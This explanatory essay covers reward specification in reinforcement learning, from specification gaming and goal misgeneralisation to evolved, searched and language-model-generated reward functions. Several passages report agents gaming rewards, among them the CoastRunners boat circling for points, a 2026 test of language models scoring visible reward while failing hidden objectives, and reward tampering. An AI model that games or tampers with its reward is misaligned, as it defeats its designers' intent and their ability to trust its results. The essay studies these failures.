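# Emergent rewards and the specification problem in reinforcement learning

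## What a reward is and why it is hard to specify

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where each reward is a single number. Researchers call the program the agent and everything it interacts with the environment. At each step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, then the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The reward function is the rule that calculates the reward from what happens. Usually a person writes this function for the task at hand, which makes the reward hand-specified.

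Reinforcement learning is appealing partly because the designer can know so little about the task. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) points out that a designer only has to be able to rate solutions, without knowing how to find one, so the agent can end up better at the task than anyone who worked on it. But the ratings have to be right, and this has proved hard enough that some researchers look instead for rewards in survival, bodily needs, competition, and tests that a computer can run. Here, an emergent reward is one that no person wrote for the task and that arises from the agent's interaction with its environment or from selection in that environment.

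Suppose a cleaning robot has ten steps to clean a floor with three units of dust on it. It receives a reward of 1 for each unit it sucks up and 0 otherwise. One policy is to suck up the three units and then stand still, which earns 3. Another is to alternate between sucking up a unit and tipping it back onto the floor, which earns 1 every second step, or 5 in total, and leaves the floor as dirty as before.

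Most agents maximise a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the designer sets γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, cleaning is worth 2.71 and tipping about 3.43, so tipping still wins. At γ = 0.5, cleaning is worth 1.75 and tipping about 1.33, so cleaning wins. Changing γ can therefore change which behaviour the agent prefers, even when the reward function stays the same.

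### Rewards "from the environment"

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the field's standard textbook, treat reward as coming from outside the agent. They count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. In a robot, that includes the motors, sensors, battery and the code that computes the reward, which leaves only the decision-making part as the agent. They draw the boundary this tightly because the reward defines the task. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, observe that an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which would make the whole framework meaningless.

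Under this convention, even a reward written by a programmer comes "from the environment". In Cart Pole, a classic exercise, the agent moves a cart left and right to keep a pole upright and receives more reward the longer the pole stays up. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, points out that this reward is part of the environment's source code, put there by people who decided what counted as good. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) still uses one symbol for the original reward function, "provided by the environment", and another for the designed one. The distinction is sensible in the mathematics, but in a benchmark somebody designed the original reward too.

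Legg and Hutter wanted a general way to give an agent a goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one, and explaining it in words would demand too much of most agents, so they used a signal that indicates how good the agent's current situation is. But if the environment is the whole universe, they point out, it contains no rewards meant for any one agent. Something has to interpret the state of the world as good or bad for the agent, much as an animal's nervous system interprets a hot surface as painful. The most accurate picture would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but treated the goal system as part of the environment because that was enough for their purposes.

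The three-part picture matters for emergent rewards because dust, temperatures, deaths and sales exist whether or not any agent is learning. An account of an emergent reward therefore has to identify what evaluates one of them as good or bad for the agent.

The convention also does not prevent the agent from interfering with the reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that any objective has a physical form, as a function stored on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and that an agent acting in the real world may be able to affect it. Reward tampering occurs when an agent acts on the process that produces the reward instead of on what the reward was meant to measure.

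### What "emergent" can mean

Calling a reward emergent can mean that something outside the agent computes it, that nobody wrote it for the task, or that it tracks what people want. It is easy to show that a reward has one of these properties and then claim, without showing it, that the reward has another.

In nearly every reward in the literature, something outside the agent computes the reward, because the textbook convention defines it that way. This doesn't tell us whether the reward is a good one. The dust counter, for example, is outside the agent but still rewards the agent for tipping.

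A more substantial property is that nobody wrote the reward for the task, and this is a matter of degree. *RDA* (2026) describes a system in which language models generate reward functions for simulated robots. No person writes those functions, but the models write them for the task, and the benchmarks' developers had already supplied a test that gives 1 for success and 0 otherwise, along with hand-crafted rewards for comparison. A video game's score is further from being written for the task, because its makers wrote it for players, perhaps years before anyone trained an agent on it. The human taste for sugar has no author at all, and it is a poor guide to diet where sugar is easy to get. A reward without an author is free of an author's oversights, but nobody has tried to get it right either.

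A hand-written reward can track what people want very well. The program that mastered the board game Go received +1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise, and its makers wanted it to win. Mathewson adds that even there, someone had to choose a computable definition of a won game, because Go's rule sets disagree in rare cases. Whether a reward is hand-written therefore doesn't settle whether it tracks what people want, and each reward needs its own evidence.

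### The specification problem

The specification problem is the difficulty of giving an agent an objective that, when maximised, produces what people want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) made this problem measurable using small grid worlds, each with two functions. The agent receives the reward function R but cannot see the performance function R\*, which expresses what people actually want it to do. Where R and R\* differ, the agent faces a specification problem.

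In one of these worlds, the agent loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal cell, but a box stands in the way. The shorter route pushes the box into a place from which the agent cannot move it back, while a slightly longer route keeps the move reversible. The visible reward, R, ignores where the box ends up, so the shorter route scores higher. The hidden measure, R\*, subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two of the standard learning algorithms of the day, and both learned to collect R quite well while doing badly on R\*. They expected this, since neither algorithm gave the agent any way to learn that the box's position mattered. The set-up is artificial because R\* is written down. Outside the laboratory, it is only implicit in what the designer hopes to see.

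Roy explains why it is hard to write a better R. A designer pictures certain situations and checks that the function would encourage the right behaviour in them, but an agent exploring a large environment gets into situations the designer never pictured. Patching the function afterwards is awkward because rewards accumulate over time, discounting distorts them, and the function's components compete with one another.

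Sony AI's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo shows how designers patch a reward. Mathewson recounts that its designers first rewarded it for progress along the track. The agent then learned to follow behind a fast opponent, which earned it the progress reward without the risk of a collision, so the designers added a reward for overtaking.

Rewarding an agent only for the final outcome avoids some of these problems but can slow training. OpenAI's team for the game Dota 2 used a weighted mixture of signals chosen by experts on the game, and also tried rewarding the agent based only on whether it won or lost. Training with only the win-or-lose reward was about ten times slower and stalled for a while partway. Designers are therefore tempted to add more frequent rewards, but each one gives the agent something else to pursue for its own sake.

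### A boat in a lagoon

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known failure of this kind. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players understand that the aim is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

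The trained agent steered its boat in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The score was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. It may have been a good proxy for human players, most of whom enter a race intending to finish it regardless of points, but it stopped serving its purpose once a learner pursued only the points. The game's makers wrote the scoring for human players, not to train an agent to race, and OpenAI's researchers found it ready-made. Although something outside the agent computed this reward, it still did not track what the researchers wanted.

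Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking, but *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses that term only for what a model learns during training, and studies specification gaming as something a trained model does in use, such as flattering the user. By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the red block over instead of stacking it.

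The CoastRunners boat's behaviour has been attributed to badly designed reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal. Potential-based shaping is a known safeguard, and the cleaning robot illustrates the idea behind it. If the robot loses 1 for every unit of dust it tips out, the loop gives a reward of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 …, which totals 0 over ten steps, while cleaning still gives 3. In general, the designer assigns each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and adds a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the task's own reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop cancel, so the agent gains nothing from them by going in circles, and the policy that was best under the task's own reward remains the best. This guarantee covers only the bonus, so if the task's own reward is wrong, as a points total was for a boat race, potential-based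 shaping preserves the mistake.

A more basic obstacle is that the reward signal does not distinguish desirable surprises from undesirable ones. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move with which the Go program AlphaGo astonished experts in its match against Lee Sedol. Both were unexpected ways of scoring well, and the researchers say they have no objective way to tell the desirable kind from the undesirable. The difference depends on what people wanted, which is missing from the signal. Better algorithms do not help, because a strong learner may find a loophole that a weak one misses, so a given flaw in the reward tends to do more harm as agents improve.

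*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) supports this with tests of frontier language models on text versions of the gridworlds. Without any training on the tasks, the models earned high visible reward in several of the worlds but failed the hidden objective. One apparent success, in a world about accepting interruption, resulted from a misunderstanding of the environment. Further reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. Models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters were competent enough at the start to go straight to a strategy that earned adequate reward, and training entrenched that strategy before they had ever tried the safe one.

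### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but not in new situations.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated it with CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward on every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training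 levels greatly reduced the problem, which is encouraging for cases where a designer can guess which two goals the agent needs to distinguish.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, it shared the environment with an expert that knew the order, and it learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, even though it repeatedly received negative rewards and could observe them. The paper uses "goal" to mean only that the agent's behaviour is consistent with pursuing one, and its definition does not require the agent to represent or desire that goal.

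They also describe a world with no separate test phase. An agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As it became good at chopping, it cleared nearly all of them and earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint. When the experimenters allowed regrowth to stop altogether, it drove the trees extinct. The agent's own growing skill produced the new situation, and the same could happen to any agent that learns while depending on its environment's resources.

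Checking the reward when the agent goes wrong is a practical way to tell the two failures apart. The boat in the lagoon was outscoring people, which points to a misspecified reward, while the CoinRun agent had misgeneralised and was running past its only source of reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both can happen at once, when an imperfectly specified goal also generalises badly. Emergent rewards change who or what supplies the reward, which addresses at most the first failure, because an agent can misgeneralise from a reward of any origin.

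### A reward for every new environment

The practical case for another source of reward rests more on the labour of writing reward functions than on these failures. Mathewson separates two problems that researchers often treat as one. The RL Problem is how to maximise a given reward efficiently, and the Reward Problem is where the reward comes from, who designs it and how. Most researchers have been able to work on the RL Problem alone because they test their methods on benchmarks that include a reward function. People built those environments and could build the reward along with them. "But, we do not program the world", Mathewson writes. An agent in the real world would keep meeting unfamiliar situations, and reinforcement learning would not work there if a person had to write a reward function for each one before learning could begin. The difficulty is greatest for problems that people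 do not know how to solve themselves, which are also where reinforcement learning is most promising.

Colleagues have told him that algorithms are worth studying whatever the reward. He replies that claims of generality look weak when every test used a signal that the tester had designed. Colleagues have also told him that nobody asks researchers in supervised learning where their labels come from. He replies that people increasingly do ask, and should.

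He considers whether reward functions might evolve, or whether agents might propose them to one another, and thinks evolution could work but might take a very long time. He still expects rewards to come from people, who will in any case judge whether the resulting behaviour is intelligent or worth having. He therefore asks for better ways of turning human judgement into reward, such as training a model on many people's preferences.

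That seems a fair reading of his argument, which shows that writing rewards task by task does not scale. But the argument gives no reason to think that a reward found in the world would be any closer to what people want than one they wrote, and the lagoon is a reason to doubt it. The candidates for such a reward vary enough to need separate treatment. At one end is a single simple reward in a world so rich that, on one hypothesis, maximising it would require every kind of intelligence. At the other are measured consequences such as exam results, which David Silver and Richard Sutton call grounded rewards.

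For each reward, we can ask what produces the number, what a person still had to choose, and what went wrong or could go wrong. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the program produced the number, which was the score. The game's makers had chosen where to put the targets, and OpenAI's researchers had chosen to treat the score as a measure of racing, but the boat went round in circles instead of racing.

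## Searching for reward functions that serve a given measure of fitness

Evolution is the usual example of a process that produces rewards nobody designed. Some of those rewards, such as the pleasure of eating, serve an obvious need, but others do not. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), note that hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and that monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Animals are more likely to have evolved this curiosity, because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, than to have learned it. One influential theory held that they learn it because exploring has led them to food, but children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned much about where exploring leads.

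In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) had already proposed a way to imitate this process on a computer. A person writes a fitness function, which scores an agent's whole life, and a program searches for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest score.

### The best reward for a given learner

Before the search begins, the researchers fix a learner A, a set R of candidate reward functions, a distribution P of environments, and the fitness function F, which turns the history h of a whole lifetime into one number. The best reward function is then

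r\* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R,

where the expectation E averages over environments drawn from P and over the lifetimes that A might live in them while learning from r. In practice the search goes like this:

1. Take a candidate reward function r from R.
2. Draw an environment from P and place a new learner in it.
3. Let the learner live out its lifetime, adjusting its policy to collect as much of r as it can.
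4. Score that lifetime with F.
5. Repeat in other environments, average the scores, and move on to the next candidate. At the end, keep the candidate with the highest average.

The learner never receives F. It learns only from r, and F matters only when the program compares one candidate with another.

Within a lifetime, the agent learns facts about its own environment, such as which corner the food is in. The search for a reward function spans many such lifetimes, so the reward function it finds reflects what holds in all the environments, such as the value of finding food.

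An obvious candidate is the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent only for gaining fitness. If R includes it, the best reward function in R must do at least as well. The experiments tested whether another reward could do better.

### What the searches found

The 2009 paper's first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gained 1 unit of fitness for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty. The best penalty was 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties around it helped. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for much longer, but they rewarded this so heavily that the agent did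 not eat often enough.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, searched for rewards in the same world using genetic programming, which breeds and mutates small programs. Fitness was still the amount of food eaten. Given the same inputs as the exhaustive search, the agent's hunger and thirst, genetic programming found a better reward function because it could choose values between those on the original list. Adding up to four irrelevant random numbers as inputs slowed the search relatively little, which is encouraging for larger problems, though the result comes from one tiny world.

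The 2010 paper reports two experiments. The first, Boxes, used another 6 by 6 grid, in which walls with gaps separated four rooms. Two of the four corners held a box, which gives six possible environments. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it during that step. Once fully open, a box had a 10 percent chance of closing at each step. Fitness was the number of times the agent ate.

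Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. In one condition, food was available throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, lifetimes lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half, so the agent could not gain any fitness during that time.

The best reward function beat the best fitness-based one in both conditions. In the condition with the empty first half, the best reward function gave the agent 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, depending on the boxes, and −0.05 for most steps on which it was hungry. When a box was half-open, a hungry agent lost only 0.01, which gave it a reason to open boxes even when they were empty. Agents with this reward "played" with the boxes for 10,000 steps, so they knew how to get to the boxes and open them by the time food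 appeared. They then ran back and forth between the two. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly loitered beside one box and waited for it to close. As with thirst, the extra reward could be too strong. With some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

The researchers designed the environments to make play worthwhile. They chose the 10 percent closing rate by experiment so that running between the boxes would work better than waiting at one, and they chose which reward values to try after experience with the same environments. The result therefore shows that a search can find a reward for handling objects when handling them is worthwhile, but not how often it would be worthwhile in an environment that nobody had designed to make it so.

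In the second experiment, Foraging, the agent lived in a 3 by 3 grid whose rows were dead-end corridors. A worm sat at the end of one corridor, and the agent could see it only from that cell. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. Fitness was the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. The agent planned its moves with a model it learned from experience. The model treated the current observation as the complete state, so it could not track which corridors the agent had just checked.

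The candidate reward functions had the form

r = β₁ × (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place. The second term is close to 1 for something the agent has not done for a long time and 0 for something it did on the previous step. It is an intrinsic reward, one that depends on the agent's own state or learning rather than on success at a task.

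| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It got stuck in places where it had found food before, because its model predicted more food there. The best reward function gave most of its weight to novelty, which kept the agent checking the corridors systematically for its whole life. Potential-based shaping could not have done this, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the best policy under the agent's faulty model was the one that got it stuck.

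Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp distinction between rewards for outcomes such as eating and rewards for activities such as play. Both came out of the same search because both raised fitness, one more directly than the other. This seems right, but the word "emergent" only partly applies here. The researchers put the novelty term in the formula because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search found the balance between novelty and food.

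### Rewards that compensate for a limited learner

Rewarding an agent for something other than fitness can produce more fitness than rewarding fitness itself. Suppose an agent lives for ten steps and starts with empty hands. At any step it can eat a crumb, which adds 1 to its fitness. If its hands are empty, it can instead pick up a stone, which adds nothing. If it is holding a stone, it can crack a nut, which adds 5 and breaks the stone. The best plan is to alternate between picking up stones and cracking nuts, for a total fitness of 25.

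Now suppose the agent always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. If its reward is its fitness, a crumb gives it 1 and a stone gives it 0, so it eats crumbs all its life and reaches a fitness of 10.

With a bonus of 2 for every step that ends with a stone in its hand, the agent picks up a stone, because 2 is more than the 1 it gets for eating a crumb. It then cracks a nut for 5 rather than keeping the stone and eating a crumb for 1 + 2 = 3, and starts again. Its fitness is now 25. With a bonus of 6, keeping the stone and eating a crumb earns 7, so the agent keeps its first stone and eats crumbs for the remaining nine steps. Its fitness is then 9, less than with no bonus at all. The bonus has to be between 1 and 4 to work.

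An agent that plans all ten steps ahead responds differently to the same bonuses:

| Bonus for holding a stone | Fitness of the short-sighted agent | Fitness of the agent that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3.5 | 25 | 13 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |

A reward function that helps a weak learner can harm a stronger one. The agent that plans ahead does not need a bonus, and the bonus of 3.5 that is ideal for the short-sighted agent harms it. With that bonus, the agent that plans ahead earns more reward over its whole life by keeping one stone until the last step than by using stones up.

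Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied this dependence on the learner. They argue that an agent's goals should often differ from its designer's because real agents have limits. In one experiment they returned to the three corridors, this time let the agent see the worm, and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. An agent that planned zero steps ahead acted at random whatever its reward. The worm was never more than eight steps of planning away, so an agent that planned at least eight steps ahead behaved optimally when rewarded only for eating. Between these depths, a better reward helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two more steps ahead.

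In the version with the hidden worm, the agent ate 0.0745 worms per step with the best reward function they found, compared with almost none when they rewarded it only for eating. An agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.1153 per step, so the better reward function made up for much of the first agent's poor memory, but not all of it.

In the Dark Room experiment, the agent had a different limit, as it could not tell two cells in the middle of the grid apart. When it was rewarded only for eating, it kept entering and leaving this dark area on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function for this agent penalised it for going where its model had been making errors, so it took the longer route around the dark area. This raised its intake from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step, close to the 0.0903 achieved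 by the best agent that avoids the dark area.

The same reward function also worked well in a second world, where a fan blew the agent away from the food. The agent ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0335 when it was rewarded only for eating. This is modest evidence that such rewards carry over to new worlds, since the two worlds had similar layouts and the learner was the same in both.

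Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent would gain nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's goal, because it could already pursue that goal perfectly. Substitute rewards should therefore help less as agents improve. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, make a similar argument about people. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best, in evolutionary terms, by simply trying to maximise its number of descendants. People lack that understanding, so evolution gave them desires for things like food and sex.

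If the conjecture is right, the fitness function matters more as learners improve. A limited learner may never find the behaviour that exploits a flaw in the fitness function. With an unlimited learner, the designer may as well use the fitness function as the reward, and the agent will then find any behaviour that scores well on it, including behaviour nobody wanted.

A search can also produce a reward function that contradicts the designer's preferences. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) put an agent in a world where it could eat worms, worth 0.04 each to the designer, or use them as bait to catch fish, worth 1 each. Fishing took about 12,000 steps to learn. It became worthwhile at lifetimes of 26,000 steps when the agent had the best reward function for each lifetime, but only at 40,000 steps when the reward was the designer's own values.

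For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the agent had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. The best reward function for those lifetimes strongly rewarded eating worms and penalized eating fish, the reverse of the designer's preference. This was right for that agent and lifespan, but if the agent were left running for longer, its reward function would still discourage it from eating fish, and the human taste for sugar may have a similar history.

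### Habitats

In all these searches, people wrote a fitness function for the task and usually a list of possible rewards. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) describes a system developed at Google DeepMind that needs neither. Language models write reward functions as short Python programs, then mutate and combine them over several generations. The system trains a separate policy on each reward function, and each reward–policy pair is one member of a population.

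The system then scores every policy with every reward function. The results form the cross-fitness matrix, in which the entry F[i, j] is the average total reward that policy i collects when reward function j does the scoring. The diagonal entries show how well each policy does on the reward it was trained for, and the others show how well its behaviour happens to serve different rewards. Pair i survives if

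F[i, i] = max F[k, i] over all policies k, and F[i, i] > F[random, i].

Each policy must score at least as high on its own reward as any other policy in the population, and higher than one that acts at random. Suppose one policy is trained to lay out cards in ascending order and another to lay out ascending cards with equal gaps. If the first scores 8 on its own reward and the second scores 9 on that same reward, the first policy and its reward are removed from the population. In one run, a policy trained on a more complicated arithmetic reward eliminated four specialists this way, and for a while the population had a narrower range of behaviour.

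A language model called the Planner is meant to counteract such narrowing. It receives the matrix and two summary figures. Specialist quality measures how close each policy comes, on average, to the population's best score on that policy's own reward. Behavioural diversity is the average difference between the policies' rows in the matrix. When quality is high but diversity is low, the Planner is instructed to explore, so it specifies more radical changes. It chooses which survivors to use as parents and describes each change, and a second model, the Mutator, writes the code.

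Bolouri and colleagues tested the system in a card world with no built-in objective and in three simulated bodies: a cart with a pole, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged "cheetah". They compared it with two simpler versions. In Independent Generation, the language model wrote each new reward function without seeing earlier survivors. In Direct Mutation, it modified the survivors without a Planner. The figures below are averages over the four environments, with three runs in each:

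| Method | Specialist quality, all generations | Specialist quality, final generation | Behavioural diversity, final generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Generation | 0.740 | 0.747 | 0.155 |
| Direct Mutation | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.218 |
| Habitats | 0.779 | 0.853 | 0.383 |

Habitats' main advantage is in diversity, where it led in the final generation in all four environments. But the researchers acknowledge that this comparison lacks a common standard, because each method's diversity depends on the particular rewards it generated.

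The methods were tested on ten card tasks written before the search began and kept out of it. For each method, a controller was trained on each task to switch between 15 finished policies, then compared with a policy trained from scratch on that task for 20,000 episodes. A score of 0.5 means the two did equally well, with ties counting as half a win. After 10,000 episodes, the controller scored 0.617 with Habitats policies, 0.533 with Direct Mutation policies and 0.467 with Independent Generation policies.

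This is evidence that the policies are reusable, but the margin is modest. On five of the ten tasks, the Habitats controller and the policy trained from scratch both averaged exactly 10, so most of the difference came from the other five. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to produce the 15 policies.

### What would make an evolved reward wanted

A reward function in Habitats survives because a policy can learn it within the training budget and no other policy does better on it. The Planner adds pressure for variety. None of this requires the behaviour to be useful. One survivor, the Downward Stroller, rewarded the cart for travelling at a steady speed with its pole hanging straight down. The usual aim in that environment is to keep the pole upright, so most people would count this behaviour as failure. The survival rule can also eliminate a reward that people would value if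 it is too hard to learn in time.

Human preferences still enter the system through the human writing that language models learn from and through the instructions. Bolouri and colleagues ask the models for a "SIMPLE and interesting objective" and give them examples. Their description of the cheetah's world lists "running backward" among its suggestions, yet they present a cheetah that gallops backwards as their clearest case of behaviour that arose without a target. The hopper's description suggests hopping as high as possible, and one of the hopper's surviving rewards was for doing that. The models still had to turn the suggestions into working reward functions, and many of the card games go well beyond the examples. But nobody can tell from these runs which behaviours would have appeared without the examples.

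People also wrote the ten test tasks that provide the evidence of usefulness. Habitats is probably best seen as a way to produce varied skills before anyone knows which ones they will need, and someone still has to choose among them. The researchers recommend human approval before any real-world use, partly because automatically generated objectives could produce unintended goals or exploit flaws in an evaluation.

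### The specification moves to the selection criterion

These methods remove the hand-written reward, but each still uses a hand-written rule to decide which rewards to keep. If that rule contains the specification, changing only the rule should change the resulting reward.

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) describes roughly this kind of search in the video game Pong. The researchers divided the screen into three strips: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles, and behind the agent's own paddle. Each candidate reward function assigned every strip a reward of 1 or 0, which the agent received while the ball was there, making eight possible functions. They then selected among these functions for three different goals.

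| Goal the researchers selected for | Surviving reward function |
|---|---|
| Winning points | 1 when the ball is behind the opponent's paddle |
| Losing points | 0 everywhere |
| Keeping the ball in play | 1 unless the ball is behind the agent's own paddle |

The game, the learner and the eight candidate rewards were the same each time, but a different reward survived for each goal. The result for losing is less informative than the others, because an agent that never receives a reward learns nothing and loses anyway, several other candidates did about as well, and the researchers broke ties at random. Even so, the experiment supports the claim that the agents' behavior depended on what the researchers selected for.

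If OpenAI's researchers had searched for a reward function for the CoastRunners boat using the game's points as the fitness function, a reward for circling in the lagoon would have scored higher than a reward for finishing the race. The search would have reproduced their mistake, and the mistake might have been harder to spot because the reward function would no longer have been based explicitly on points.

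There is still a good argument for moving the specification to a fitness function, which can be simple because it only has to score whole lifetimes, after they end. In a game like Dota 2, where learning from wins alone was slow, a search could use winning as the fitness function and look for a more frequent reward that leads to it, instead of relying on experts to guess one. Sorg adds that a designer's criterion could in principle depend on things the agent cannot observe.

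The search requires a lot of computation because each candidate reward function needs at least one full round of learning. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, reduce this computation by adjusting the reward function gradually during a single agent's lifetime. Any search method can exploit flaws in the fitness function. If a candidate leads agents to interfere with the scoring, and this raises their scores, the search will keep that candidate.

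So the search helps when people can recognise success but do not know which reward would lead a particular learner to it, and not when they cannot say what success is. Sorg explicitly assumes that designers understand their own preferences, although he notes that they often do not. In his example, a designer penalises a self-driving car for crashing and rewards it for arriving, then discovers that it drives on the shoulder because nothing in the reward discourages that. A fitness function based on the same two considerations would not discourage it either.

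Habitats is a partial exception. Its survival rule is also hand-written, but it isn't meant to describe what people want, so a person has to make that judgement later, when choosing among the policies. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) puts the judgement first. Its method starts with a description of the task. People then work out, with guidance, which outcomes they care about, and compare alternatives to narrow down how much weight each outcome should get. Other researchers use feedback from users to adjust the reward as the agent works, or drop the designer's criterion and let agents survive or die in a simulated world.

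## Simulated creatures selected only by survival

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman of Bellcore released simulated creatures into a world of food and predators, with no fitness function to score them. The creatures could breed whenever they had enough energy. A creature that starved or was killed by a predator left no more offspring, and its reward function disappeared unless its relatives carried it too. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, call this kind of fitness "endogenous" because it emerges from everything a creature does and encounters in its life.

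### Inherited goals and learned behaviour

Ackley and Littman called their method evolutionary reinforcement learning. Every creature had two small neural networks, which are formulas with adjustable numbers called weights. The evaluation network took in what the creature could see, along with internal readings such as its energy level, and produced a single number for how good the situation was. The action network took in the same information and picked a step in one of four directions. Creatures inherited the evaluation weights and the starting action weights, with occasional mutations. Learning changed only the action network during a creature's life.

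The reward was the change in the evaluation from one step to the next:

rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the creature's input at step t and E is the output of its evaluation network. Suppose the output is 0.5 when a plant is three cells away and 0.7 when it is two cells away. A step towards the plant gives a reward of 0.2, and learning makes the creature more likely to take that step the next time it is in the same situation. A step back gives −0.2 and has the opposite effect.

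This reward has the same form as the undiscounted shaping bonus Φ(s′) − Φ(s), but it is not added to a task reward. Whether the creature learns useful behavior therefore depends on how well the evaluation network rates situations. A creature that inherited a high rating for being near predators would learn to approach them and would probably die before it could breed.

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world with new settings because the original publication left out most of the settings and the code. The world is a grid of 100 by 100 cells containing plants, trees, walls and carnivores. A creature can hold 100 units of energy and uses 0.3 on each move. Eating a plant provides 100 units and eating a corpse provides 50. Hitting a wall or meeting a carnivore removes a tenth of full health,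 but carnivores cannot see a creature that has climbed a tree. A creature with at least 60 units of energy can reproduce, which uses 50. It dies when its energy or health reaches zero.

### Learning with and without evolution

Ackley and Littman measured how long populations survived. Populations that both learned and evolved lasted longest. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

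One likely reason is that death provides little information. A creature dies once, after thousands of moves, and its death doesn't show which move was the mistake. Ackley told the journalist Kevin Kelly, who describes the work in *Out of Control*, that he had looked for the "dumbest, least informative teacher" possible and settled on death. An inherited evaluation network gives the creature feedback at every step instead.

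Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each kind and stopped any trial that reached 2,000 steps:

| How the creatures chose their moves | Average steps before the population died out |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 |
| Fixed random weights | 905.4 |
| Random moves | 863.8 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 |

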